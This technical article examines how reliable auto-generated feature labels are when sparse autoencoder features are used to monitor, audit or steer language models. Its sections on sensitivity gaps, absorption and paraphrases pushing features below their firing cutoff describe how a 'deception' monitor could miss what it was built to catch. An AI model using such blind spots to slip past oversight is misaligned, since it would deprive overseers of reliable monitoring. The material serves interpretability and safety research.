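# Reliability of feature labels for auditing and monitoring language models across languages

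## What is a feature label, and how is one made?

A feature label is a short description in ordinary language, such as "deception" or "diseases and conditions", attached to a feature, which is one component of a language model's internal activity. A feature is active on only some inputs, and its label is a guess at what those inputs have in common. Another language model usually makes the guess, because the dictionary of features for a single layer can have from about 16,000 to a million entries, too many to read through by hand.

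People use labels to find features. Someone who worries that a model deceives its users can search a public directory for "deception" and pick a feature with that label. They might then use the feature as a monitor, which flags suspect activity while the model is in use, or as evidence in a model audit, an investigation of the whole model for unwanted behaviour or goals. They might also use it for steering, which means changing the model's output by adding the feature's direction to its activations or suppressing that direction. These uses depend on different parts of what a user takes the label to mean, and the procedure that produces labels gives direct evidence for only a small part of that meaning.

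### Activations and the trouble with neurons

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a long list of numbers for that token, called activations. Labelled features often come from the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer updates by adding its own output. Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model often used in work on labels, has 62 layers and so 62 versions of this list for every token.

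A single neuron, one unit in one layer, is the obvious thing to label. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. OpenAI acknowledged on its page of the same title that the vast majority of the explanations scored badly and that the technique did worse on larger models.

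Part of the trouble is probably that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The likely cause is superposition, in which a model stores concepts in overlapping directions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do* (Liu and Deng, 2026) gives the usual explanation that a model has to do this because it represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the model must store three concepts. It can give each concept its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The first neuron's activation changes for all three concepts and the second's for two of them, so no label that names one concept fits either neuron, even though each concept has its own direction. When two concepts occur together, their vectors add up to one pointing exactly opposite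 the third, so the arrangement only works if concepts rarely occur together.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

If a language model represents concepts as directions in its activations rather than as single neurons, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be used to look for those directions. An SAE is a small network that is trained without a list of concepts to find. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, credits *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and colleagues, 2023), among others, with establishing that SAEs give useful decompositions of language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2024) then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

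In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, an SAE takes an activation $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, and computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. It gives every one of $M$ features a score, where $M$ is much larger than $n$, and the firing rule $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. The right-hand equation is the decoder, and it is easier to read as a sum:

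$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i} f_i\, d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$ (a column of $W_{dec}$) and $f_i$ is the strength with which the feature fires. If twenty features fire, the SAE has rewritten the activation as a constant plus twenty directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping the number of firing features small. In its simplest form the loss is

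$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0,$$

where the last term counts the nonzero strengths and $\lambda$ sets how much each one costs. For the SAEs they released, McDougall and colleagues mostly replaced the plain count with a penalty for straying from a target number.

SAEs commonly use one of two rules to decide which features fire. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. If the feature's raw score $z_i$ is above $\theta_i$, then $f_i = z_i$; otherwise $f_i = 0$. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero, so a score high enough for a feature to fire in one sentence can be too low in another. Some SAEs combine the two rules. The Llama Scope suite, for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, used TopK with $k = 50$ in training and then converted to thresholds.

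*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports figures for one JumpReLU dictionary of 16,384 features, for layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B. An average of 22.4 features fired at the last token of a text. The thresholds ranged from about 201 to 5,198, with a median of 339. A feature with the median threshold fires at a score of 340 but not at 338. Only 11.6% of the features that fired scored within 10% of their threshold. That figure doesn't count silent features that scored just below theirs.

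An inactive feature is also hard to interpret because an SAE can divide up a concept awkwardly. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the SAE may split the concept across several features, or a specialised feature may absorb cases that a broader one should cover. For example, a feature for skiers might fire on a sentence where a feature for athletes does not. In both situations, they note, an inactive feature does not show that the information is absent from the model.

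Liu and Deng treat a feature as a pair of encoder weights and a decoder direction. The encoder weights determine when the feature fires, and the decoder direction determines what the firing adds to the activation. One may be easy to interpret even if the other is not. Setting a feature to zero subtracts $f_i d_i$ from the residual stream, and a description of when the feature fires does not specify how that subtraction will affect the output.

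Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) said they released Gemma Scope, a free suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, because training SAEs for a whole model is expensive. Its successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has SAEs at three places in every layer, for both the pretrained and chat-tuned models. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the DeepMind team wrote that it had deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs. McDougall and colleagues remain interested in applying SAEs to problems such as debugging strange model behaviour, and they list the robustness of claims about interpretable features among the open questions.

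An SAE's loss function has no term for meaning, so training produces only a numbered list of directions. The names have to be added in a separate step.

### From firing texts to a published label

In auto-interpretation, a language model writes the labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic pipeline. Researchers run the model and its SAE over a broad range of text, then show an "explainer" model some passages on which the feature fires and have it write an explanation. A "scorer" model then uses only that explanation to tell passages where the feature fires from passages where it doesn't. Most people look up labels on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features, their labels and tools for working with them. Feature 4327 at layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B is a convenient example because Karne recorded two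 labels for it there.

The first step is to choose the texts. For a feature in a layer-16 dictionary of the pretrained Gemma-3-27B, Neuronpedia lists 392,802 passages of 256 tokens each from the Pile, a large and mostly English text collection. For a feature of the chat-tuned version, it lists 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens from two sets of chatbot conversations. Karne calls the model plain Gemma-3-27B, which is Neuronpedia's name for the pretrained version, so the examples for feature 4327 probably came from the Pile. Software then computes the feature's strength at every token and keeps the passages with the highest peaks, which are called the feature's top-activating examples.

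The labelling model is given only a tiny share of the cases in which a feature fires. A different Olympic feature, in the small model GPT-2, fires on 0.012% of tokens according to Neuronpedia, or about one in 8,300. At that rate, a feature would fire roughly 12,000 times in the 100 million tokens of the Pile sample, and the labelling model is given perhaps ten of those.

The information given to the labelling model depends on the prompt. Bills and colleagues listed each token beside its activation, one per line, according to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* is a newer method, which the site pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the model that generated one of the two labels for feature 4327. It provides 24 tokens around each activation peak, the peak token itself, and the ten output tokens whose scores the feature raises most. Those ten tokens are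 found by multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns activations into scores for the next token (logits). For the GPT-2 feature, the list starts with "Olympic", "medal" and "Olympics", which are very clear clues to the label.

The labelling model then writes a phrase, following instructions to be brief. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) explains that Neuronpedia changed its approach because the older prompt produced padding such as "tokens related to the word 'story'", which is slow to read and takes up room on a crowded screen. The older prompt also missed features whose role is to predict the next token. For example, the token after every activation peak of one feature was an 8, which the old method labelled "citation numbers" and the new method labelled "say 8". Lin acknowledges that a method based on lists of tokens may do worse on subtle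 patterns across longer passages, though he had not yet found a clear example. This limitation could matter a good deal for a concept like deception, which is seldom expressed in a single word.

For feature 4327, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Olympic athletes" and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote "Olympic athletes and comebacks". Karne found that the feature fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English and Russian, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Such a skier would normally compete in the Paralympics, so "Olympic athletes" is close to the right topic but slightly too narrow, which seems typical of a decent label.

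The next stage is meant to be scoring the label against unseen passages, but a label can be published without a score. Neuronpedia displays "No Scores" for one chat-model feature labelled "here in different languages". Labels go through little other filtering before publication. The feature from the chat-tuned model mentioned above is labelled "athletic performance", with the labelling model's rationale still attached. The rationale relies on the word "increased" and the possibility that "athletic" and "helps" follow it, but the output tokens that the feature promotes have no visible connection to sport. Another feature in the same model has three labels on Neuronpedia. Claude Haiku 4.5 described it as "proper nouns and named entities across multiple languages and domains", GPT-4o mini as descriptions of network communication, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as "Slavic patronymics like 'ovich'".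 The Gemini label came from a different prompt than the other two, so the disagreement is not purely between models. Even so, a user who saw only one label would get a very different idea of the feature depending on which one it was.

Labels can also change. Karne found that Neuronpedia attaches no date or version to a label and may replace it, and so released saved copies of the labels retrieved on 24 and 25 May 2026. Much of this looseness is because labels are cheap to make. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with around $200,000 using earlier methods. Neuronpedia now lets users search over 50 million features and similar directions, including by the meaning of the label. At that scale, people often read only a feature's label.

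### What a user reads into a label

Some labels describe spelling, formatting or particular tokens. Karne had a language model sort 5,238 Sonnet labels for features that fired on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it. The model classed 3,494 as describing content and 1,413 as describing surface form. The content labels are the ones people want for safety work, and a user who relies on one accepts up to four separate claims.

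Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, supply most of the structure. They read an explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs that refer to the concept, and separately as a claim that the neuron has a causal role in how the model handles that concept. "Only" and "all" can fail independently. Let $A$ be the set of inputs on which a feature fires and $C$ the set of inputs that contain the labelled concept. Then

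$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}.$$

The precision of feature 4327 drops if it also fires on text about film stars, and its sensitivity drops if it fails to fire on half of all sentences about Olympic rowers. Nobody can collect every text about a concept, so researchers estimate sensitivity on inputs that resemble or restate those on which the feature already fires.

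Response range is the claim that precision and sensitivity hold across languages, scripts, wordings and contexts. An average can hide a failure in one language. Suppose a hypothetical test set is 95% English and 5% Serbian, and a feature detects 95% of the English cases but only half of the Serbian ones. Its overall sensitivity is $0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.50 \approx 0.93$, which looks fine unless the results are split by language. Finally, effect is the claim that changing the feature changes the matching behaviour. For example, strengthening a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" should make the model talk more about Olympic athletes.

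Auto-interpretation provides much better evidence for some of these claims than for others. Top-activating examples give some evidence of precision, but only where the feature fires most strongly. They can't show which relevant texts the feature misses, because the procedure starts from texts on which it fired. They also cover only the languages and registers in the chosen corpus. The evidence about effect is the list of promoted tokens, which describes the feature's direct effect on the next word and can be calculated from the weights without an intervention.

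How much this matters depends on how the label is used. A monitor mainly needs sensitivity, across the whole range of inputs that users might send, because a miss leaves unflagged something it was built to catch. Poor precision causes false alarms, which are tolerable until people stop reading them. In an audit, the requirement depends on the inference. An auditor who sees a "deception" feature fire and concludes that the model represents deception is relying on precision. Ruling out deception because the feature doesn't fire relies on sensitivity and range, and is much riskier given how labels are made. Claiming that the feature *causes* the behaviour also relies on effect.

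Steering requires a feature to have the effect its label describes in every language where the steered model will be used. The other requirements don't always apply. For example, a researcher who adds the feature's direction at every token doesn't need the feature to fire there. Suppression does require the feature to fire, because it subtracts $f_i d_i$, and $f_i$ is zero when the feature is inactive. If a feature doesn't fire on a concept in some language, subtracting it can't suppress the concept there.

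In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly distinguish interpretability from usefulness. They call a feature semantically interpretable if its description can be used to make discriminating predictions about when the feature fires or what it does. They call it useful if it helps with a stated task more than the alternatives do. They also ask whether an explanation is mechanistically faithful, meaning that it identifies computation the original model uses. A feature may predict sentiment, work for steering sentiment, or represent the model's own judgement of sentiment, and evidence for one does not establish the others. They argue that a feature can remain useful for control even if the account of its mechanism turns out to be wrong.

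The paper also grades the evidence for a feature's description. A description has moderate support if it successfully predicts whether the feature fires on unseen positive and negative examples. Stronger support requires deliberately difficult negatives, counterexamples, and a description that distinguishes the feature from similar ones. A label gets the lowest grade if its only evidence is a set of selected activating examples, as with an unscored entry in a directory.

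## How well do labels predict features within one language?

A label can be wrong about a feature even within English. Researchers usually check a label by scoring it, but the standard scores mostly measure how well it fits texts on which the feature fires. They provide little information about texts that fit the label but on which the feature doesn't fire. Researchers who searched for texts that fit the labels found that most features with good scores fired on them, but a minority with equally good scores didn't.

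### How a label earns a score

OpenAI introduced simulation scoring along with its neuron labels for GPT-2 XL. A language model reads the label and some passages, without access to the neuron's activity, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted strengths $s_t$ and the real strengths $a_t$ over all tokens $t$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}.$$

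A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations. The test used ten passages per neuron, five containing its strongest activations and five chosen at random. OpenAI found that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8. It interpreted such a score to mean that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. It also warned that even these labels might predict activations very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation.

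Detection, the scoring step in the pipeline from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, takes less compute because the scorer only has to decide whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. The test treats the label as a yes-or-no classifier because an SAE feature fires in less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a paper on writing labels in a structured notation, uses a typical configuration of 50 passages on which the feature fires and 50 random ones, each 32 tokens long. The firing passages come from ten bands of activation strength, so the test includes weak activations as well as strong ones.

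In a variant called fuzzing, the scorer sees certain tokens marked and judges whether the feature fires on them. A label can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose a feature fires on "the", but only before the name of a sporting event, and its label is "the word 'the'". The label does well on fuzzing because it identifies the right token in every firing passage, but badly on detection because nearly every random passage also contains "the".

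Scores also depend on how the test is set up. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in auto-interpretation scores to pipeline choices, so a 0.9 from one pipeline may not be comparable to a 0.9 from another.

### How a feature can miss most of its concept and still score well

Suppose one passage in 2,000 is about Olympic athletes. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fires on a fifth of those passages and on nothing else, so its precision is 1 and its sensitivity is 0.2. In a detection test, the scorer correctly accepts all 50 passages on which the feature fires, since they are all about Olympic athletes. A random passage has only a 0.04% chance of being about Olympic athletes without making the feature fire, so there is a 98% chance that the 50 random passages include no such passage. If so, the label gets a perfect score even though the feature misses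 four out of five relevant passages. The tester would need about 2,500 random passages to expect one miss.

Paulo and colleagues write that detection measures both precision and recall because it includes silent passages. That is true of the test sample, but the sample has very different proportions from ordinary text. If $A$ again stands for firing and $C$ for the concept, Bayes' rule gives the sensitivity as

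$$P(A \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(C \mid A)\,P(A) + P(C \mid \bar{A})\,P(\bar{A})}.$$

In ordinary text, the hypothetical feature has $P(A) = 0.0001$, $P(C \mid A) = 1$ and $P(C \mid \bar{A}) \approx 0.0004$, so $P(A \mid C) \approx 0.2$. The detection test raises $P(A)$ to 0.5 and keeps the other two probabilities the same, so $P(A \mid C) \approx 0.9996$. Because firing is 5,000 times as common in the test as in ordinary text, misses make up a very small share of the cases where $C$ holds.

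Simulation has the same weakness. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron labeled "year 2000 and 2001" that fires only on "2000". If a share $p$ of passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is $1 - (1-p)^5$, or about $5p$ when $p$ is small. With $p$ at 0.1%, the random passages would not include "2001", and so would not expose the error, about 99.5% of the time.

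One remedy is to write test passages from the label instead of relying on existing text. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report generative accuracy, a measure of whether a model that has read the label can write texts that make the feature fire. They tested Neuronpedia labels for two layers in each of three open models. Generative accuracy was 16% to 38% for the default labels, written by GPT-4o mini, and 19% to 56% for labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

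Some of those low numbers reflect poor labels rather than unreliable features. One feature in Gemma 2 9B had the default label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about HTML buttons fits that label, but the feature's activation on it was zero. With a label that named the Dart programming language, the test text activated the feature very strongly. The feature was narrow, and the old label was too broad. A test that starts from a label can't by itself distinguish an overly broad label from an unreliable feature.

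### What the strongest examples leave out

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* also tested high-scoring labels on better-chosen sentences. The researchers sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it, and the researchers put each one in a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those tokens fitted the label. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found that over 95% were valid.

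The neurons fired on 64% of the cases that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the cases they fired on fitted the labels. (The paper calls these figures precision and recall, respectively, but in the terms used here they are sensitivity and precision.) A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled "color-related words", fired on violet and pink but not on magenta.

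The original scores did not help identify the better labels. Their correlation with the new results was −0.1, partly because every label in the sample had scored at least 0.8, so the scores varied little. The labels also described neurons in an old model, so the error rates may not apply to SAE features. More than 30% of these labels contained the phrase "related to". Vague wording of this kind, such as "mentions of pizza and related food items", makes it impossible to calculate a neuron's sensitivity without first deciding which foods count as related, and labels for SAE features probably have the same problem.

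Top-activating examples can also mislead readers about what a unit responds to in general. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meanings of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, the top examples began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, the top examples described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Someone who saw only one of these sets would have labelled the neuron with confidence. The neurons in the study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of English text.

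The paper attributes this partly to differences between the collections. A simple linear classifier could tell from BERT's activations which collection a sentence came from, so each collection occupied its own region of activation space. The most extreme sentences along a given direction therefore depend on which collection is used. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the extreme ones tend to resemble each other even if the direction has no overall meaning. Anyone applying a label written from Pile examples to another kind of text should therefore check it on that text first.

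A feature's apparent meaning can change with activation strength, even within one collection. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from the top examples with labels written from examples across the whole range of strengths. Labels from the top examples were often concise and specific but failed to describe the weaker activations. Labels from examples sampled evenly across ten bands of strength could be too broad to mean much. In image models, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that the highest activations accounted for only a small part of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs causing weaker activations were often very different from those causing the highest. People who check labels by hand can also miss these differences. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, crowdsourced evaluations typically cover only the highest-activating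 inputs, which makes their results unreliable.

If a monitor raises an alarm whenever a feature's activation is above zero, many of its alarms may come from weak activations that the label describes poorly.

### Testing features on look-alike texts

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested, without using labels, whether a feature fires on new texts that resemble its examples. For each feature, they collected 15 short extracts on which it fired, including the ten with the strongest activations and five sampled with a preference for stronger activations. Each extract contained the activating token and ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini read the extracts, with the activating tokens marked, and wrote ten new texts with the same shared properties. The feature's sensitivity was the share of those ten texts on which it fired.

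They deliberately left labels out of the prompt. In early trials, adding an automatic description made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general. This setup is the opposite of the one used for generative accuracy, and it makes a miss much easier to interpret because a bad label can't have caused it.

The main test used a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The team sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061. Each had to fire at least 15 times in two million tokens and still fire on at least 90% of its own extracts after the team shortened them. The second condition makes the results easier to trust, because it excludes features that would fail on short texts only for lack of context. It also favours simple features. A feature that recognises deception from the course of a conversation would probably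 be excluded, so the test provides no information about it.

Most of the remaining features had high sensitivity. Of the 2,061 features, 1,347 also had a label score of at least 0.9. Among those, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. If the texts were independent, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would fire on five or fewer about 3% of the time. It would fire on two or fewer less than once in 10,000 times, so that kind of chance can't explain the 23.

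Label score and sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24. Some of the disagreement came from features with poor label scores but high sensitivity. Most of these looked interpretable on inspection, and their low scores seemed to be noise in the automatic scoring. Filtering a directory by label score would therefore discard some good features and keep a few with very low sensitivity.

GPT-4.1-mini may have written texts that didn't closely resemble the features' real examples. To check, annotators rated 102 texts without knowing where each came from, using only features with label scores of at least 0.9. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts on which the feature had failed to fire "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of the 24 genuine examples. They called only one of the 62 "unrelated". They rated all 16 texts written for other features as unrelated or only weakly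 related.

This is good evidence that most of the misses were real, though the check was small and at least one of the paper's authors was an annotator. A remaining flaw is that some generated texts opened with the words meant to activate the feature, and texts with little preceding context failed more often. Eight well-labelled features fired on none of their ten texts, and the abrupt openings may explain three of these failures.

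### How a specific feature can silence a general one

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named one cause of these gaps, absorption, in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Tian and colleagues illustrate it with a "math" feature that does not fire when a more specific "algebra" feature does. Training produces this pattern because it penalizes the number of features that fire.

Suppose the language model represents mathematics with a direction $m$ and adds a second direction $a$ when the mathematics is algebra. The two directions have length 1 and are at right angles. A geometry text then has the activation $m$, and an algebra text has $m + a$. The tidy solution is a mathematics feature with direction $m$, which fires on both texts, and an algebra feature with direction $a$, which fires only on the algebra text. Both reconstructions are exact, and each firing feature adds $\lambda$ to the loss, so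 the loss on the algebra text is $2\lambda$.

Now let the algebra feature's decoder direction be $m + a$. That feature can reconstruct the algebra text alone, provided the mathematics feature stays silent. If the mathematics feature has encoder weights $m - a$, its scores on the two texts are

$$(m - a)\cdot m = 1, \qquad (m - a)\cdot(m + a) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

The feature fires on geometry but not on algebra. Both reconstructions are still exact, but the algebra text adds only $\lambda$ to the loss, so training favours this version.

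The top-activating examples of the mathematics feature would be about geometry, calculus and so on, so "mathematics" would look like an excellent label. The other feature's direction still carries the information about mathematics on algebra texts, but a user who watches only the mathematics feature will miss it. A "deception" feature could have a similar gap if the dictionary also had a feature for forged documents. The gap is hard to guess from the label because it depends on which other features the SAE happened to learn.

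### How a change of wording can push a feature below the cutoff

A feature can also become inactive because its score was only just high enough before. In a TopK SAE, only the features with the $k$ highest scores are active. Suppose $k$ is 3 and two features score far above the rest. An "Olympic athletes" feature is third with a score of 4.11, and another feature is fourth with 4.10. If someone rewords the sentence and these two scores become 4.08 and 4.12, the Olympic feature becomes inactive, although its score fell by less than 1%.

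Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, a preprint from September, measured how often this happens. They define a firing feature's margin $m_i(x)$ on text $x$ as its score minus the cutoff, which is the highest score among the features left out. A paraphrase $x'$ changes the margin by some amount $\eta_i$, so that

$$m_i(x') = m_i(x) + \eta_i,$$

and the feature drops out if $\eta_i < -m_i(x)$. If paraphrasing shifts margins by similar amounts for different features, those with small margins should drop out most often.

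Researchers trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts, and reviewed the paraphrases by hand. A feature fires only if it ranks in the top 128 and has a positive score. Among features that fired, 94.1% of the eighth closest to the cutoff dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of the eighth farthest from it. In one illustrative case, a feature ranked 128th for "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language" and fell to 155th when GPT-4o reworded the sentence as "BIGBANG is a musical group that surpasses language barriers". That feature may not have fired on the original sentence, because many of the illustrative cases had scores of zero or below.

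The same thing happens with JumpReLU, where each feature has its own threshold. For a public Gemma Scope SAE on Gemma 2 9B, Huang and colleagues found that 61.8% of the cases nearest the threshold dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 1.5% of those farthest from it. This matters more for users of public labels, because many of the features they look up come from JumpReLU SAEs. Checking how far a feature is above its threshold on the relevant texts may therefore be an easy and useful precaution, since a feature well above it is less likely to drop out when somebody rephrases those texts.

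To find out what makes the cutoff crowded, the team trained SAEs with every combination of three dictionary widths (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288) and three values of $k$ (32, 64 and 128), using three random starts for each. They focused on "rare" features, defined as those that fire on between 0.5% and 5% of activations. Averaged over the widths, the sensitivity of these features fell from 0.645 to 0.591 to 0.497 as $k$ increased. Averaged over $k$, sensitivity barely changed with width, at 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 from narrowest to widest.

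Letting more features fire makes them less reliable because a larger $k$ moves the cutoff down to where scores are bunched together. With $k$ at 32, the lowest-scoring feature that fired and the highest-scoring one that did not were within 0.01 of each other on 10% of texts, compared with 54% with $k$ at 128. Reconstruction improved as $k$ increased, so someone who chose an SAE by its reconstruction error would have picked the one with the less stable rare features.

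The team then tried a repair. They added a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\,\big[\gamma - \big(a_i(x') - B_R(x')\big)\big]_+ .$$

The index $i$ runs over the features that fire on the original text, $a_i(x')$ is a feature's score on the paraphrase, and $B_R(x')$ is a smoothed average of the $R$ scores just below the cutoff on that paraphrase. The bracket is zero if the feature's score exceeds this average by at least $\gamma$ and positive otherwise. The penalty therefore pushes the SAE to keep the feature's score above those of the features most likely to replace it.

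On texts not used to choose the settings, rare-feature sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555, and reconstruction hardly changed. A less selective repair that widened every gap at the cutoff lowered sensitivity, quadrupled the reconstruction error and left about a quarter of the dictionary's features never firing.

Part of the gain from the successful repair may come from features firing more readily on all text. In a separate check of rare features that fired on a text, the share that also fired on its paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755. But the share that fired on a paraphrase of a different text also rose, from 0.452 to 0.507, so the gap between the two grew only from 0.238 to 0.248. The repair also had little effect outside GPT-2, adding 1.7 points on a Qwen model and subtracting 0.8 on Gemma 2 9B.

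### Does a wider dictionary make features less reliable?

Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider, while Huang and colleagues found that width hardly matters but $k$ does. The two also disagree about the effect of the number of active features. Tian's team found slightly higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active features. Several differences between the experiments could explain these disagreements.

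| | Tian and colleagues | Huang and colleagues (main experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M | GPT-2 small |
| Dictionary widths | About 4,000 to 1 million | 3,072 to 12,288 |
| Test texts | New texts resembling mostly strong examples | Paraphrases of texts on which the feature fired at all |
| Activations tested | Individual tokens | One average over the whole text |
| Features included | At least 15 firings in 2 million tokens, robust to shortening | "Rare" features firing on 0.5% to 5% of activations |
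| Wider dictionary | Lower sensitivity | Almost no change |
| More active features | Slightly higher sensitivity | Much lower sensitivity |

The choice of test texts probably explains the disagreement about active features. Tian's texts imitate a feature's strong examples, on which the score is usually well above the cutoff. A larger $k$ lets more features fire, which lowers the cutoff, so a good imitation clears it more easily. Huang's test includes every text on which a feature fires, however weakly. A larger $k$ then adds many borderline cases that wouldn't have fired at a smaller $k$, and these lower the average. If this is right, the two results are compatible. A larger $k$ makes a feature more dependable on clear examples of its concept, but it also adds many weak activations that depend on the exact wording.

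The TopK rule doesn't explain the disagreement about width, because sensitivity fell with width in all seven kinds of SAE that Tian and colleagues compared. Each kind had about 80 active features, including TopK SAEs with exactly 80. Huang's fourfold increase from 3,072 features may be too small to reveal the effect, since Tian's largest dictionaries are far bigger. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million, and the decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fire. Huang also found a decline on Gemma 2 9B, where rare-feature sensitivity fell from 0.672 with 16,384 features to 0.647 with 65,536, with $k$ fixed at 64.

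Tian's numbers seem the better guide for someone choosing features from a public directory, because they come from large public SAEs and individual tokens. Huang's main experiment averages the activations of a whole text before applying an SAE trained to reconstruct single tokens, which could be why supposedly rare features fired on 45% of unrelated paraphrases. Huang's definition of "rare" would also exclude a feature like GPT-2's Olympic one, which fires far less often. Huang's evidence about margins is more useful than the estimate of how often features fail, because the margin result held across several layers of GPT-2 and for JumpReLU too.

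Current evidence favours using the narrowest dictionary that has a suitable feature. A wider dictionary may offer a more specific label, such as "forged invoices" instead of "fraud", but the specific feature is probably a little less dependable, and it can also make the general feature less dependable through absorption.

### Can random directions earn good labels too?

If a labeller can find a pattern in anything, a sensible label is poor evidence that the SAE has found something the model uses. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this on BERT by asking annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in the top-activating sentences for 80% of neurons and 82% of randomly chosen directions, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. Most of the patterns were therefore real, but neurons were no more likely to have one than random directions.

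Later studies ran similar checks on SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Labels for the SAEs' features scored about as well as labels for features from trained models. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but fixed parts of the SAE at random values. Label scores came close to those of a fully trained SAE.

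A fairly good reply to the first of these results is that a network with random weights still processes real text, and its activations still depend on which token it is reading. An SAE can recover that dependence, so a feature may fire on "Olympic" and deserve the label "the word 'Olympic'". The score correctly measures how well the label fits the feature, but it is not evidence that the model has learned a concept, since a random network has learned nothing.

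This reply works better for labels about words than for labels about ideas. If features from an untrained network can get high-scoring labels, then a feature with a high-scoring "deception" label may just be firing on words like "lie" and "secretly". Testing this would require texts that contain those words but no deception, and texts that involve deception but use none of the usual words.

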